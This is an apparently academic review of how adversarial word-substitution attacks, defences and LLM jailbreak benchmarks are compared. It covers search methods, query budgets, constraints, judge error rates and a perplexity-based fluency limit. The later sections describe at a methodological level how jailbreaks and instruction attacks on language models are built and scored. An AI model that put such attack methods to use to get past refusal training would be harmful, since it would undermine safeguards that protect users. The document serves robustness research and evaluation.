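| Search method | Queries on MR | Queries on Yelp | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by unknown token | 40 | 232 | 6 times |
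| Greedy | 69 | 1,480 | 21 times |
| Beam of width 8 | 303 | 9,674 | 32 times |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,063 | 8,257 | 8 times |
| Particle swarm | 2,078 | 28,971 | 14 times |

If the number of queries used by greedy and beam search grew exactly with the square of the text's length, it would be 58 times as high on Yelp. The actual increases are smaller, probably because a successful attack stops long before it has changed every word. The genetic algorithm's maximum number of queries doesn't depend on length, but its average still rises eightfold, presumably because longer reviews need more generations.

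The genetic algorithm uses more than three times as many queries as beam search with width 8 on short texts, but slightly fewer on reviews.

### Repeated queries

Yoo and colleagues report that particle swarm optimization needed, on average, 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with width 8. They excluded one scenario as an outlier, BERT on SNLI with counter-fitted substitutes, and including it raises the average to 10.8 times. The median ratio in their table is only 3.7, so a few scenarios on short texts pull up both averages.

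In the outlier, the swarm search took 1,248 queries per success and the beam search took 18. Repeated queries almost certainly explain most of this gap. Six candidates allow at most 2⁶ − 1 = 63 perturbations, which happens when each candidate is for a different word. A few inputs may have had many more, but when a search makes over a thousand queries in spaces this small, most of them must be repeats.

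The benchmark seems to count cached repeats as queries, so it probably overstates how many queries an attacker would need for a genetic or swarm search on short texts.

### Does the order of the words matter?

Ranking by unknown token beat a random order in all 15 scenarios, but by an average of only 1.4 points in the counter-fitted and WordNet spaces. In the HowNet space the average was 9.4 points, and the gap reached 20 points for BERT on Yelp (92.3% compared with 72.3%).

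Jin and colleagues had found a much larger effect of word order for TextFooler, but they kept the share of changed words the same, so an attack that started with unimportant words could not compensate by changing more. The benchmark lets a search change every word that has a valid substitute, so a bad order often leads to more changes instead of failure. On MR with WordNet, successful attacks on BERT changed 17.3% of the words when the order was random and 14.1% with the unknown-token ranking.

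The random-order results also show that the code must have departed from the published pseudocode, which ends a ranked search at the first word that has no valid substitute. Most words have no neighbour in the counter-fitted embeddings at a similarity of 0.9, so a random-order search that stopped at the first such word would almost always fail. Against BERT on MR, random order trailed plain greedy search by only three points (17.6% compared with 20.6%).

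Random order and gradient ranking are ahead at the smallest budgets, because neither uses queries to measure each word's importance by removing or replacing it. With larger budgets, black-box rankings usually do at least as well as the gradient ranking. The unknown-token ranking matched or beat it in 12 of 15 scenarios, and the deletion ranking did so in 9. On SNLI with HowNet, the gradient ranking reached 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order. Yoo and colleagues don't explain the gap, which is too large to be due to chance.

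White-box access still saves time. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, replacing TextFooler's deletion-based word ranking with a gradient-based one made the attack about twice as fast. This helps in adversarial training, where the person running the attack owns the model and needs thousands of examples.

### PWWS and the genetic algorithm

Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is useful. It beat plain greedy search in only two scenarios and made more queries in eight. They report that greedy search led by 2.5% on average, but the success rates in their table give an average lead of 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.5% is probably a relative difference.

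The verdict fits short texts better than long ones. All eight scenarios in which PWWS used more queries than greedy search involve MR or SNLI. On Yelp, PWWS used between a quarter and half as many queries as greedy search. With WordNet against BERT, ranking by unknown token reached 55.3% with 232 queries, PWWS reached 58.2% with 395, and greedy search reached 63.2% with 1,480. PWWS also beat the unknown-token and deletion rankings in every scenario. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries per review could reasonably choose PWWS.

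The case against the genetic algorithm is stronger, because it had a higher success rate than beam search with width 8 in only one of 15 scenarios. That scenario was the LSTM on MR with counter-fitted substitutes, where the difference was 0.4 percentage points, or two inputs out of 500. The genetic algorithm also used more queries than beam search in 11 scenarios.

Yoo and colleagues say in their summary that PWWS and the genetic algorithm often do worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed. For the genetic algorithm, the claim about success is true only on long texts. Its success rate was lower than that of plain greedy search in five scenarios, all on Yelp, and higher in the other ten. Against BERT on MR with WordNet, it was six points higher. But the genetic algorithm always used more queries than greedy search, and on short texts beam search could reach about the same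 success rate with fewer queries.

### The quality of the altered texts

Yoo and colleagues measured the quality of the altered texts by the share of words changed, the similarity to the original measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the rise in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so a large rise suggests the altered text reads less naturally. The table shows results for BERT on Yelp with WordNet.

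| Search method | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of width 8 | 4.5% | 0.945 | 46% |
| Greedy | 4.8% | 0.943 | 50% |
| PWWS ranking | 6.1% | 0.937 | 66% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 0.932 | 77% |
| Ranking by unknown token | 9.0% | 0.924 | 92% |
| Particle swarm | 9.7% | 0.922 | 111% |
| Random order | 11.2% | 0.914 | 125% |

Beam search changes the fewest words in nearly every scenario, but plain greedy search comes close and sometimes ties. Both compare all available changes at each step, so they need fewer changes to reach the model's decision boundary. Particle swarm optimization copies many words at once from its best texts and has no step that undoes unnecessary changes. On a 152-word review, beam search would change about 7 words and particle swarm optimization about 15.

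These comparisons include only inputs that every search method broke. This is the right way to compare the methods, because searches that solve harder inputs would otherwise look worse for doing so, but it limits the table to easier inputs. For BERT on MR with counter-fitted substitutes, the weakest search succeeded on 17% of the 500 inputs, so the comparison includes at most 85 texts. The table also leaves out the extra successes that make the swarm attractive on Yelp, which may need many more changes.

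The similarity figures for MR are also inconsistent with the WordNet space's requirement that every text have an angular similarity of at least 0.9 to its original. The averages for MR, which the paper also describes as angular similarities, are all below that minimum, ranging from 0.827 to 0.871. Perhaps the code applied the threshold to cosine similarity instead, which would correspond to a minimum angular similarity of about 0.856. Six of the ten averages for BERT would still be too low.

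The code may have skipped the test for short texts, as TextAttack's TextFooler recipe does, or compared each text with the previous step's text instead of the original. Skipping the test would make the WordNet space looser than the paper describes, but by the same amount for every search method. Comparing with the previous step's text would be more serious, because the ten methods would no longer share exactly the same search space.

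People didn't rate any of the texts, so the benchmark measures how well each search finds texts that pass the automatic constraints. A reader might not accept some of those texts.

### Choosing a search method

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two. For texts longer than a few sentences, they consider importance ranking the most practical choice, but suggest beam search or particle swarm optimization if only the success rate matters.

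The recommendations should also include plain greedy search. Its success rate was on average only 2.1 percentage points below that of beam search with width 8, which used between 1.6 and 6.8 times as many queries and produced texts of almost the same quality.

The advice about genetic and swarm searches also depends on their settings. Both used a population of 60 and a limit of 20 rounds, which Alzantot and colleagues chose for the genetic attack and the swarm paper copied. These are still the defaults for the swarm search in TextAttack. More rounds might well have helped the genetic algorithm on Yelp, the only dataset on which it lost to greedy search. A smaller population might have helped both methods under a tight query budget, because 60 copies of a short sentence, each with one changed word, contain many duplicates. The budget plots cover only these settings, so they don't show how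 well either search could do if it were tuned for a given budget.

Finally, the query counts cover only successful attacks, but an attacker also pays for the failures. If a search succeeds on a share p of inputs, and uses q_s queries on average when it succeeds and q_f when it fails, then the cost of each adversarial example it finds is

q_s + q_f × (1 − p)/p

At a success rate of 95%, a search fails about once for every 19 successes, so the second term adds little unless failures take far more queries. The genetic algorithm's rate against BERT on MR with counter-fitted substitutes is 21.8%, which means 3.6 failures for every success. Yoo and colleagues don't report q_f, but the genetic and swarm searches normally run all 20 rounds before failing, while a ranked search stops after one pass through the words. Counting failures would therefore probably strengthen the case for importance ranking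 on long texts, especially under strict constraints.

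## Later challenges to the benchmark: simple heuristics and standardized search spaces

Even with a fixed search space, a benchmark is a poor test of search methods if the space is so small or so full of adversarial examples that any method does equally well. Berger and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, after a more sophisticated search failed to beat methods that hardly used the victim model. They concluded that TextAttack's benchmark tasks were too easy and its constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box attacks.

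### A gradient estimate against nearest neighbours

Berger and colleagues adapted zeroth-order optimization, which had worked well against image classifiers. A black-box attacker can't compute gradients, but can estimate them by changing the input slightly and seeing how the output moves. For a small step h in a direction u, the slope of the model's score f in that direction is approximately

(f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h

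The attacker combines estimates in several directions to decide which way to move the input. The steps can be arbitrarily small for images, but a text attack can only step from one word's vector to another's, so each estimate uses a query on an actual substitute word.

This estimate did not improve on the existing searches under strict constraints, but it helped slightly without constraints, where each word has many more possible substitutes.

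The constrained result makes sense because most words had no valid substitute and the rest had only two or three on average. Trying those directly takes an attacker about as much work as estimating which one is best.

The much simpler heuristics picked substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours without using the victim model to find the most harmful one. They queried the model only to test whether the changed text fooled it. With about a tenth of the queries, they had substantial success rates under the constraints and nearly full success without them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the baseline that resampled words could change the same word more than once.

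These search spaces are small. A 20-word review with the average number of neighbours, about 2.63 for each of five or six words, would have at most about 1,200 perturbations before the other constraints remove some. In the two-by-two experiment on MR, genetic search made 4,432 queries per input under TFAdjusted's constraints, enough to try every possible text for a typical review. It is therefore unsurprising that it beat greedy search by only 1.4 points.

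The two complaints, "too easy" and "too strict", concern different setups. Without constraints, almost any method succeeds, so a better search has no room to improve the results. Under strict constraints, most inputs probably have no adversarial example. Berger and colleagues also ran the attacks with the thresholds lowered to 0.7, and the methods that searched clearly beat the heuristics again. This is good evidence that the strict constraints had hidden the differences between search methods.

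This objection doesn't make the whole benchmark uninformative. It is strong for the counter-fitted space, but much weaker for a space that has plenty of substitutes and where some searches still fail on half the inputs. Yoo and colleagues had found a gap of almost 29 points between two searches on MR with HowNet substitutes, even though that space required a BERTScore of 0.9. The number of valid candidates seems to matter more than the threshold's value.

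### Can the constraints be both right and too strict?

Morris and colleagues set their strict thresholds by asking people which changes preserved meaning, while Berger and colleagues wanted a search space large enough to tell search methods apart. These positions are compatible, because a constraint can be right for measuring a model's robustness and still be useless for ranking search methods. If a classifier has few errors that close synonyms can expose, an accurate robustness test will find few, whichever search method it uses.

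A problem arises when a researcher loosens the constraints to get a more interesting comparison, then presents the higher success rate as evidence of vulnerability. A word similarity threshold of 0.7 lies between TextFooler's 0.5 and the 0.9 that human judgements supported. People rated TextFooler's texts well below the standard for preserved meaning, so some of the additional successes at 0.7 are probably not real errors. They can still help researchers compare search methods.

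A benchmark can use a larger search space without accepting worse texts. Longer inputs provide more words to combine, and a better source of synonyms can add candidates that readers would accept. Researchers can also run the searches under loose constraints and have people check the successful texts afterwards. But this could lower a search method's score for violating a rule that wasn't included in the search, so it's a better test of the complete attack than of the search method.

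Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed standard search spaces in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*. They varied the parts of the search space and found that the choice of space strongly affects an attack's efficiency, its success and how noticeable its changes are. They defined two spaces, SSIP for imperceptibility and SSET for effectiveness, and reran eight earlier attacks in them.

Two spaces are sensible because attackers differ in how much they need to hide their changes, and a single standard would favour one kind of attacker. It would also hide any change in how search methods rank between spaces. A method that leads in SSIP therefore needs a separate test before it is credited with leading in SSET.

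### Fixing the attack to compare defences

Papers on defences had the same problem in reverse. If one group tests its defence against an attack with 10 synonyms per word and another allows 50, the first defence may look better only because it faced a weaker attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, ran eleven defences against the same attacks and released the code as TextDefender. They limited every attack in four ways:

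- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 synonyms.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- It may make at most 50 queries per word of the text, or about 2,200 for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

Li and colleagues chose the limits on synonyms and changed words by testing five attacks on an undefended BERT. Raising the synonym limit above 50 per word, for example, hardly lowered accuracy under attack any further. Limits chosen this way keep the attacks close to full strength but don't ensure that people would accept the altered texts. They still allow an attack to change about 13 words of a 44-word news text. The similarity minimum, which seems to come from TextFooler's settings, is also much looser than TFAdjusted's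 0.98.

Poor adversarial examples matter less for comparing defences than for measuring a model's absolute robustness, because the attacks on each defence follow the same rules. The results could still mislead if a defence is particularly good at resisting changes that alter the meaning, since a model should change its prediction for some of those.

The table gives accuracy under attack (%) for some of the defences, all built on BERT. Each cell lists AG News first and IMDB second.

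| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 / 10.3 | 23.5 / 5.3 | 27.2 / 5.8 |
| Adding adversarial examples to the training data | 38.6 / 19.0 | 43.3 / 16.1 | 42.9 / 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
| SAFER | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 / 22.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 49.5 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

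FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that changes word vectors instead of words. During training, it moves the vectors in the direction that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to give the right answer. It normally keeps the vectors within a small distance of where they started. Li and colleagues created FreeLB++ by removing that limit and taking more steps. SAFER and RanMASK instead make many randomly altered copies of an input and combine the model's predictions for them.

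FreeLB++ had the best figures in five of the six columns, and its accuracy on unaltered texts was slightly higher than that of ordinary BERT. But Li and colleagues overstate the result on IMDB when they describe a large margin under all attacks. FreeLB++ led SAFER by 5.8 points against TextFooler, 2.9 against TextBugger and only 1.4 against BERT-ATTACK. They tested 1,000 texts, so each difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points if we treat the samples as independent. The two smaller leads could easily be due to chance.

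On AG News, FreeLB++ also ranked seventh of the eleven against BERT-ATTACK, behind the original FreeLB. So even with the rules fixed, the best defence depended on the attack, which testing with TextFooler alone would not have shown.

The test of the distance limit resembles what happened with attacks. With a limit of 0.01, FreeLB kept 30.5% accuracy under TextFooler, while PGD-K, a similar training method, kept 21.8%. Without the limit, they reached 45.8% and 45.2%. Most of FreeLB's advantage in that test had come from how the two methods behaved under a tight limit.

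The defender's access to the attacker's word list also made a large difference. Some defences train on a list of synonyms, and earlier papers had used the same list for the attack. Li and colleagues gave the attacker counter-fitted neighbours and the defender ordinary GloVe neighbours, then repeated the test with a shared list.

| Defence | Accuracy under TextFooler, separate lists | Shared list |
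|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

A defender who knows the attacker's synonym list has prepared for the attack's actual search space. Li and colleagues reasonably call this unrealistic, since nobody can tell an attacker which synonyms to use. They gave the attacker and defender separate lists, but about 70% of the defender's words were still in the attacker's vocabulary, and the attacker's list covered 73% of those words' synonyms. An attack using a word source with less overlap might reduce the defences' accuracy further.

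SAFER can combine its predictions by averaging the model's scores or by taking a vote. Switching from averaging to voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. The same switch raised the accuracy of a version of RanMASK that masks 5% of the words from 21.5% to 68.6%.

Voting probably didn't make the models that much more robust. When almost every altered copy votes for the same label, changing one word leaves the score near 100%, so greedy search can't use it to identify which changes help. Adversarial examples may still exist, but the search is less able to find them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when comparing defences. I think it would be more informative to keep the vote and attack it with a method that needs only the predicted label.

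Their query limit leaves a similar gap. They tried genetic and swarm searches but dropped them because they were slow and did poorly within the limit, so all three attacks in the main results use greedy search. This is practical, but a defence that resists greedy search could still fail against an attacker willing to search for longer.

Later defence papers still use TextAttack's recipes in much the same way. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting replaced words, tests four of them: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. The recipes have different constraints, so their success rates shouldn't be compared with each other, but comparing detectors on the same recipe is still fair. TFAdjusted is a good choice because a detector that catches only clumsy substitutions should do worse on it.

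### Do recent attacks hold the rules constant?

Many word-substitution attacks from 2025 and 2026 are hard-label attacks, which have access only to the predicted label. Their papers usually fix a query budget but less consistently fix what the attacks may change. Using an equal budget can even make a comparison less fair.

The clearest example is *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025), an attack that makes no queries while it creates a text. It keeps the first half of the original and has GPT-2 write a new ending, using gradients from a substitute classifier to steer the ending toward a wrong label. The paper limits the other attacks to 10 queries per input. On EDENCE, a dataset for detecting sensitive information, Q-FAKER succeeds on 54.6% of inputs, while the best of the others succeeds on 4.1% and TextFooler and PWWS succeed on none.

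But TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words. On any text of more than ten words, it runs out of queries before it can try a substitute, so its 0% was almost guaranteed. Q-FAKER also has a completely different search space, since rewriting half of a text can remove the content that earned it its label. The experiment supports the narrower point that query-based attacks are useless to someone who can hardly query the model, but it doesn't show whether Q-FAKER searches better.

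*PivotAttack* compares its attack with seven other hard-label attacks under a more sensible budget of 100 queries. The attack looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction stable. To test a set, it keeps those words, randomly masks others and counts how often the label stays the same. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it selects "great" and "character". It then replaces such words with the neighbours that keep the sentence vector closest to the original, without using queries to compare them. This is similar to the heuristics of Berger and colleagues, except that it uses queries to choose which words to replace.

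The difficulty is its limit on the share of changed words, which depends on the budget:

h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L)

Here B is the number of queries left and L the number of words. Suppose h_base is 10% and h_max is 30%. On a 20-word text, the limit stays at 30% until fewer than four queries remain, so it's almost constant. On a 150-word review, it starts to tighten when 30 queries remain, which is nearly a third of a 100-query budget but only 6% of a 500-query one. A larger budget therefore keeps the limit loose for a larger share of the attack. This could explain some of the growth in PivotAttack's lead at higher budgets, at least on long texts. Plotting success against the budget with h fixed would separate this effect from that of the extra queries.

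A fixed query budget can also favor an attack that is prepared in advance. *OASIS* (2026) compares its attack with nine hard-label attacks under such a budget, but first uses the MR dataset to search for a sequence of attack steps, which it then applies to four other datasets. If the budget covers only the queries on each new input, it leaves out this search. That may be fair if an attacker prepares once and attacks thousands of texts, but the comparison should then allow the other attacks to be tuned on MR too.

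*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* uses a cleaner design. The source of substitutes (WordNet or BERT) and the maximum number of replacements are separate settings, and the code counts queries throughout. A researcher can therefore change how the search divides the text without changing anything else. One of the searches picks the number of parts from a table of text lengths made for each dataset, so here too some preparation happens before the query count begins.

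### A recent comparison done well

*LBA* comes closest to the standard that the earlier disputes suggest. It sets three query budgets for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler needed: 50, 100 and 150 for MR, rising to 400, 700 and 1,000 for IMDB. The count includes the queries an attack uses to find its first adversarial example. Those queries matter because hard-label attacks usually begin by replacing words at random until the label changes, then try to undo or improve the replacements.

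All five hard-label attacks in the comparison start with the same procedure, so they have the same success rate (90.7% against BERT on MR with 50 queries) and can be compared on the quality of their adversarial texts. If they also use the same synonym lists throughout, the differences in quality come from how each attack improves its first adversarial example.

TextFooler's success rate with those 50 queries was only 13.7%, even though it has access to the confidence scores. TextFooler changes words one by one and has to pass a similarity test, whereas the hard-label attacks start with a heavily altered text and can count it as a success, so the gap doesn't show that having less information helps. LBA rightly leaves TextFooler out of the quality comparison at this budget because its success rate is so much lower.

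LBA's own search uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject random changes. It keeps a count of which positions have been involved in label changes and favours those positions. It can also change the same word again, which allows it to correct early mistakes. Most usefully, it estimates whether a candidate is promising before querying the victim model.

The table shows the results against BERT on MR. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples that GPT-4o still assigned to the original class.

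| Attack | Words changed, 50 queries | Words changed, 150 queries | Original label kept, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0% | 24.1% | 60.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 15.8% | 66.1% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 14.7% | 65.5% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 14.4% | 62.4% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 12.1% | 66.2% |

LBA changes far fewer words with 50 queries, but most of that advantage is gone by 150. Reporting results at several query budgets reveals this pattern, which is useful to someone with a very small budget.

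A remaining problem is that LBA optimizes a formula that combines the same four quality measures used to grade it in the main results: sentence similarity, the share of changed words, grammatical errors and perplexity. The other attacks don't all optimize this combination. An ablation suggests this doesn't fully explain LBA's advantage, because a version that used only the record of label changes, without the quality formula, still changed fewer words than TextHoaxer (19.6% compared with 21.6%).

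The GPT-4o scores are a better check, since LBA didn't optimize for them. LBA's lead over TextHoaxer shrinks to 0.1 points on MR but is larger on the other datasets, such as 5.4 points on AG News. Ten volunteers also labelled 50 MR examples from each attack, generated with a budget of 100 queries. Their labels matched the original 70.4% of the time for LBA and 67.5% for LeapAttack. With only 50 texts per attack, that difference could easily be due to chance.

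These checks also cast doubt on the success rate that all five attacks share. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the unaltered MR texts correctly, but only about two thirds of LBA's versions. Some of those versions may have fooled GPT-4o, but the volunteers' answers were similar, so for many of the 90.7% of inputs counted as successes, the alterations probably changed the correct label or made it unclear.

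## Comparing attacks on large language models under equal conditions

Attacks on a large language model that only classifies texts work much as they did against earlier classifiers, because the goal is still a wrong label. If the model writes free text instead, someone has to judge its output, and attacks have far more freedom in what they may change. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks on such models under the same fluency limit. The limit lowered success rates but did not change the average ranking of the attacks.

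### What changes when the victim writes text

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the success rate of an attack on a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the attack's inputs, f_T(x_i) is the model's output of T tokens, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another language model and makes mistakes, whereas a program can compare two labels without error.

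A synonym attack needs constraints to preserve the input's meaning, but a jailbreak can surround the request with nonsense or translate it into another language. If the model then fulfills the original request, its training has failed, however odd the input looks. An answer to a different, harmless question doesn't count, so the check on meaning moves from the constraints to the goal function, where a judge compares the output with the original request.

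The search space is also much larger. A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes per word has about 10¹⁹ perturbations, while an attack that can append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs.

### Misinformation classifiers and a combined score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, turned eight of OpenAttack's attacks on misinformation classifiers, including two built on Google's Gemma language models. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers biased news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours. It sets no minimum similarity, because they saw no easy way to choose a threshold that guarantees the label stays correct. Each altered text gets a score instead:

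BODEGA score = success × semantic similarity × character similarity

Success is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. BLEURT, a trained model, scores semantic similarity from 0 to 1. Character similarity falls as the number of character edits rises. The table shows averages over four victim models on the biased-news task, and the two similarity averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score |
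|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| PWWS | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| BAE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SCPN | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The product is 0.79 × 0.48 × 0.98 = 0.37 for PWWS and 0.60 × 0.61 × 0.97 = 0.36 for BAE. PWWS fools the classifiers on 19 more articles in every hundred, but its lower similarity cancels nearly all of that advantage. SCPN's paraphrases change the label 82% of the time but score zero because they hardly resemble the originals.

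The character score also penalizes good paraphrases. A paraphrasing attack with a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.3 would score 0.27 even if it fooled the classifier every time, about the same as DeepWordBug, which succeeded 33% of the time.

BODEGA records queries but doesn't limit them. On the propaganda task, the genetic attack scores 0.49 with 887 queries per text, and BERT-ATTACK scores 0.46 with 76. A modest query limit would probably put BERT-ATTACK ahead.

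Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure is a relative difference on one task, fact-checking, when the attacker must pass off false claims as credible. The best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model. On biased news, the best score was lower against that Gemma model (0.31) than against BERT (0.57). The results are good evidence that a larger model isn't automatically more robust, but they only weakly support the claim that it's more vulnerable.

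### The CheckThat! competition

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu et al., 2024) describes a competition that ranked six teams by their average BODEGA score. The teams attacked three classifiers in five domains. The organisers trained the third classifier on BERT-ATTACK's adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, and revealed it only a week before the deadline.

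A looser search space can raise the combined score. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) lowered a threshold for BERT-ATTACK's substitute words and doubled the number of substitutes from 36 to 72. The score rose in 14 of 15 combinations of domain and classifier. Against BERT on propaganda, the success rate rose from 69% to 80% and queries from 80 to 114, while semantic similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

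The team's BLEURT similarity scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, but human judges found that only 11% of the examples they checked had kept their meaning. One attack changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid", and another changed "did not have a soundtrack" to "did include a soundtrack". The organisers took the sample from successful attacks on fact-checking, where the team's best method had a 100% success rate against the third classifier. If the sample is representative, the share of inputs with a valid adversarial example was closer to 11%.

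Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that BLEURT averages its score over sentences, while people judged each example as a whole. That explains the gap between the score and their judgments but doesn't make the score reliable, because one altered sentence can make a false claim true.

Across all teams, the organisers' *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 examples that kept the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense. (These add up to 680, although the overview describes 600 pairs.) The last-ranked team replaced letters with look-alikes, and the judges rated its texts highly for preserving content. The judges saw only successful attacks, so the team's low rank may reflect a low success rate rather than a fault in the similarity measures.

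### Attacking the instructions

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, DeepWordBug and four other methods to alter the instructions given to a language model, such as a request to classify a review, but not the review itself. One altered instruction can cause errors on a whole dataset, so the goal function sums the model's loss over many inputs. Surveys such as *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) call this benchmark PromptBench, which is also the name of a software library.

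The word-level attacks reduced performance the most, with average drops of 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-ATTACK, compared with 17% for DeepWordBug. The introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which doesn't match these averages.

The library's paper, *PromptBench* (2023), presents ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the most robust models. Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell by 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4, but also by only 8% for UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. GPT-4 also had an easier test. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so they gave it instructions optimized against ChatGPT. The average drops for Vicuna (69%) and Llama 2 (51%) cover nine datasets, while those for the other models cover thirteen.

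Fixed collections of adversarial examples have a similar weakness. Cao and colleagues report that the widely used AdvGLUE collection came from attacks on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. A newer model may do well on AdvGLUE partly because the attacks were not designed to find its weaknesses. Quality was a problem too, since about 90% of the automatically generated texts either changed the meaning or divided the annotators.

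### Splitting jailbreaks into parts

In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers test jailbreaks on different data and victim models and often don't release their code. Their toolkit divides an attack into a selector, a mutator, a constraint and an evaluator. The mutator corresponds to TextAttack's transformation and the evaluator to its goal function. The selector chooses which candidates to develop further, which is part of what the search method does in TextAttack.

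The constraints discard candidates that are likely to fail, such as those that have drifted off topic. This saves effort but, unlike the constraints in TextAttack, doesn't define which changes are fair. Only two of the 12 recipes clearly list a constraint. Only four have a selector, because many jailbreaks apply a fixed rewriting and don't search at all. Researchers therefore can't compare search methods across most of these attacks by swapping the selector.

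In their own comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave every attack the same requests and used the same GPT-4 judge to assess the final outputs. They kept the settings from each attack's paper, so the attacks could still differ greatly in how much computation they used.

### How the judge and the output length change the success rate

Zhou and colleagues also tested five judges on 400 responses that people had labelled. If a share p of an attack's outputs are real successes, a judge will report a success rate of

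true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

The last column applies this formula to an imaginary attack that really succeeds 20% of the time.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching set phrases | 74.0% | 40.2% | 47% |
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 14.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.4% | 7.4% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 84.5% | 3.9% | 20% |
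| Llama Guard | 64.3% | 5.4% | 17% |

The phrase matcher would report a 40% success rate for an attack that never works.

The judge's instructions also affect the measured success rate. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses and found that Llama 3 70B missed 42% of real jailbreaks with one set of instructions and 6% with another that listed the kinds of harm to look for. Its false positive rate was 3% with the first set and 10% with the second. For an attack that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate would be about 31% with the first set and 52% with the second.

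A poor judge can still rank attacks correctly. If its error rates are the same for every attack, a higher true success rate produces a higher reported one. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes more mistakes on the kind of output that one attack produces, such as a refusal followed by compliance. *JailbreakEval* (2024) concludes that no single automatic judge suits every context and collects several in one toolkit so that researchers can compare their verdicts.

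Mazeika and colleagues found that output length alone could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge checked for set phrases. Presumably, a longer output is more likely to contain a phrase that signals refusal. Earlier papers used different lengths, so their figures are nearly impossible to compare.

HarmBench fixes the output length at 512 tokens, uses a set of 510 harmful behaviours, and provides its own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. It tests candidate judges on three difficult cases: outputs that refuse and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. An output counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if it got the details wrong. The success rate therefore measures how often refusal training fails, not how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

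Mazeika and colleagues used these rules to compare 18 attacks on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well against all of them. They also found at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier work. HarmBench standardizes the requests, the outputs and the judge, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as an answer to fragmented testing. But it doesn't limit how strange an attack's inputs can be.

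### Five jailbreaks under one fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues added the missing constraint. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. From these counts they estimate P(w_n | w_{n−1}), the probability that one token follows another. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

( Π 1/P(w_n | w_{n−1}) )^(1/7)

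An input passes if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every window. This limit was chosen so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, and it is loose. If six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100, the seventh can have a probability as low as 1 in 10²⁰ without breaking the limit. The limit is the same for every victim model because it uses simple counts instead of the victim's predictions.

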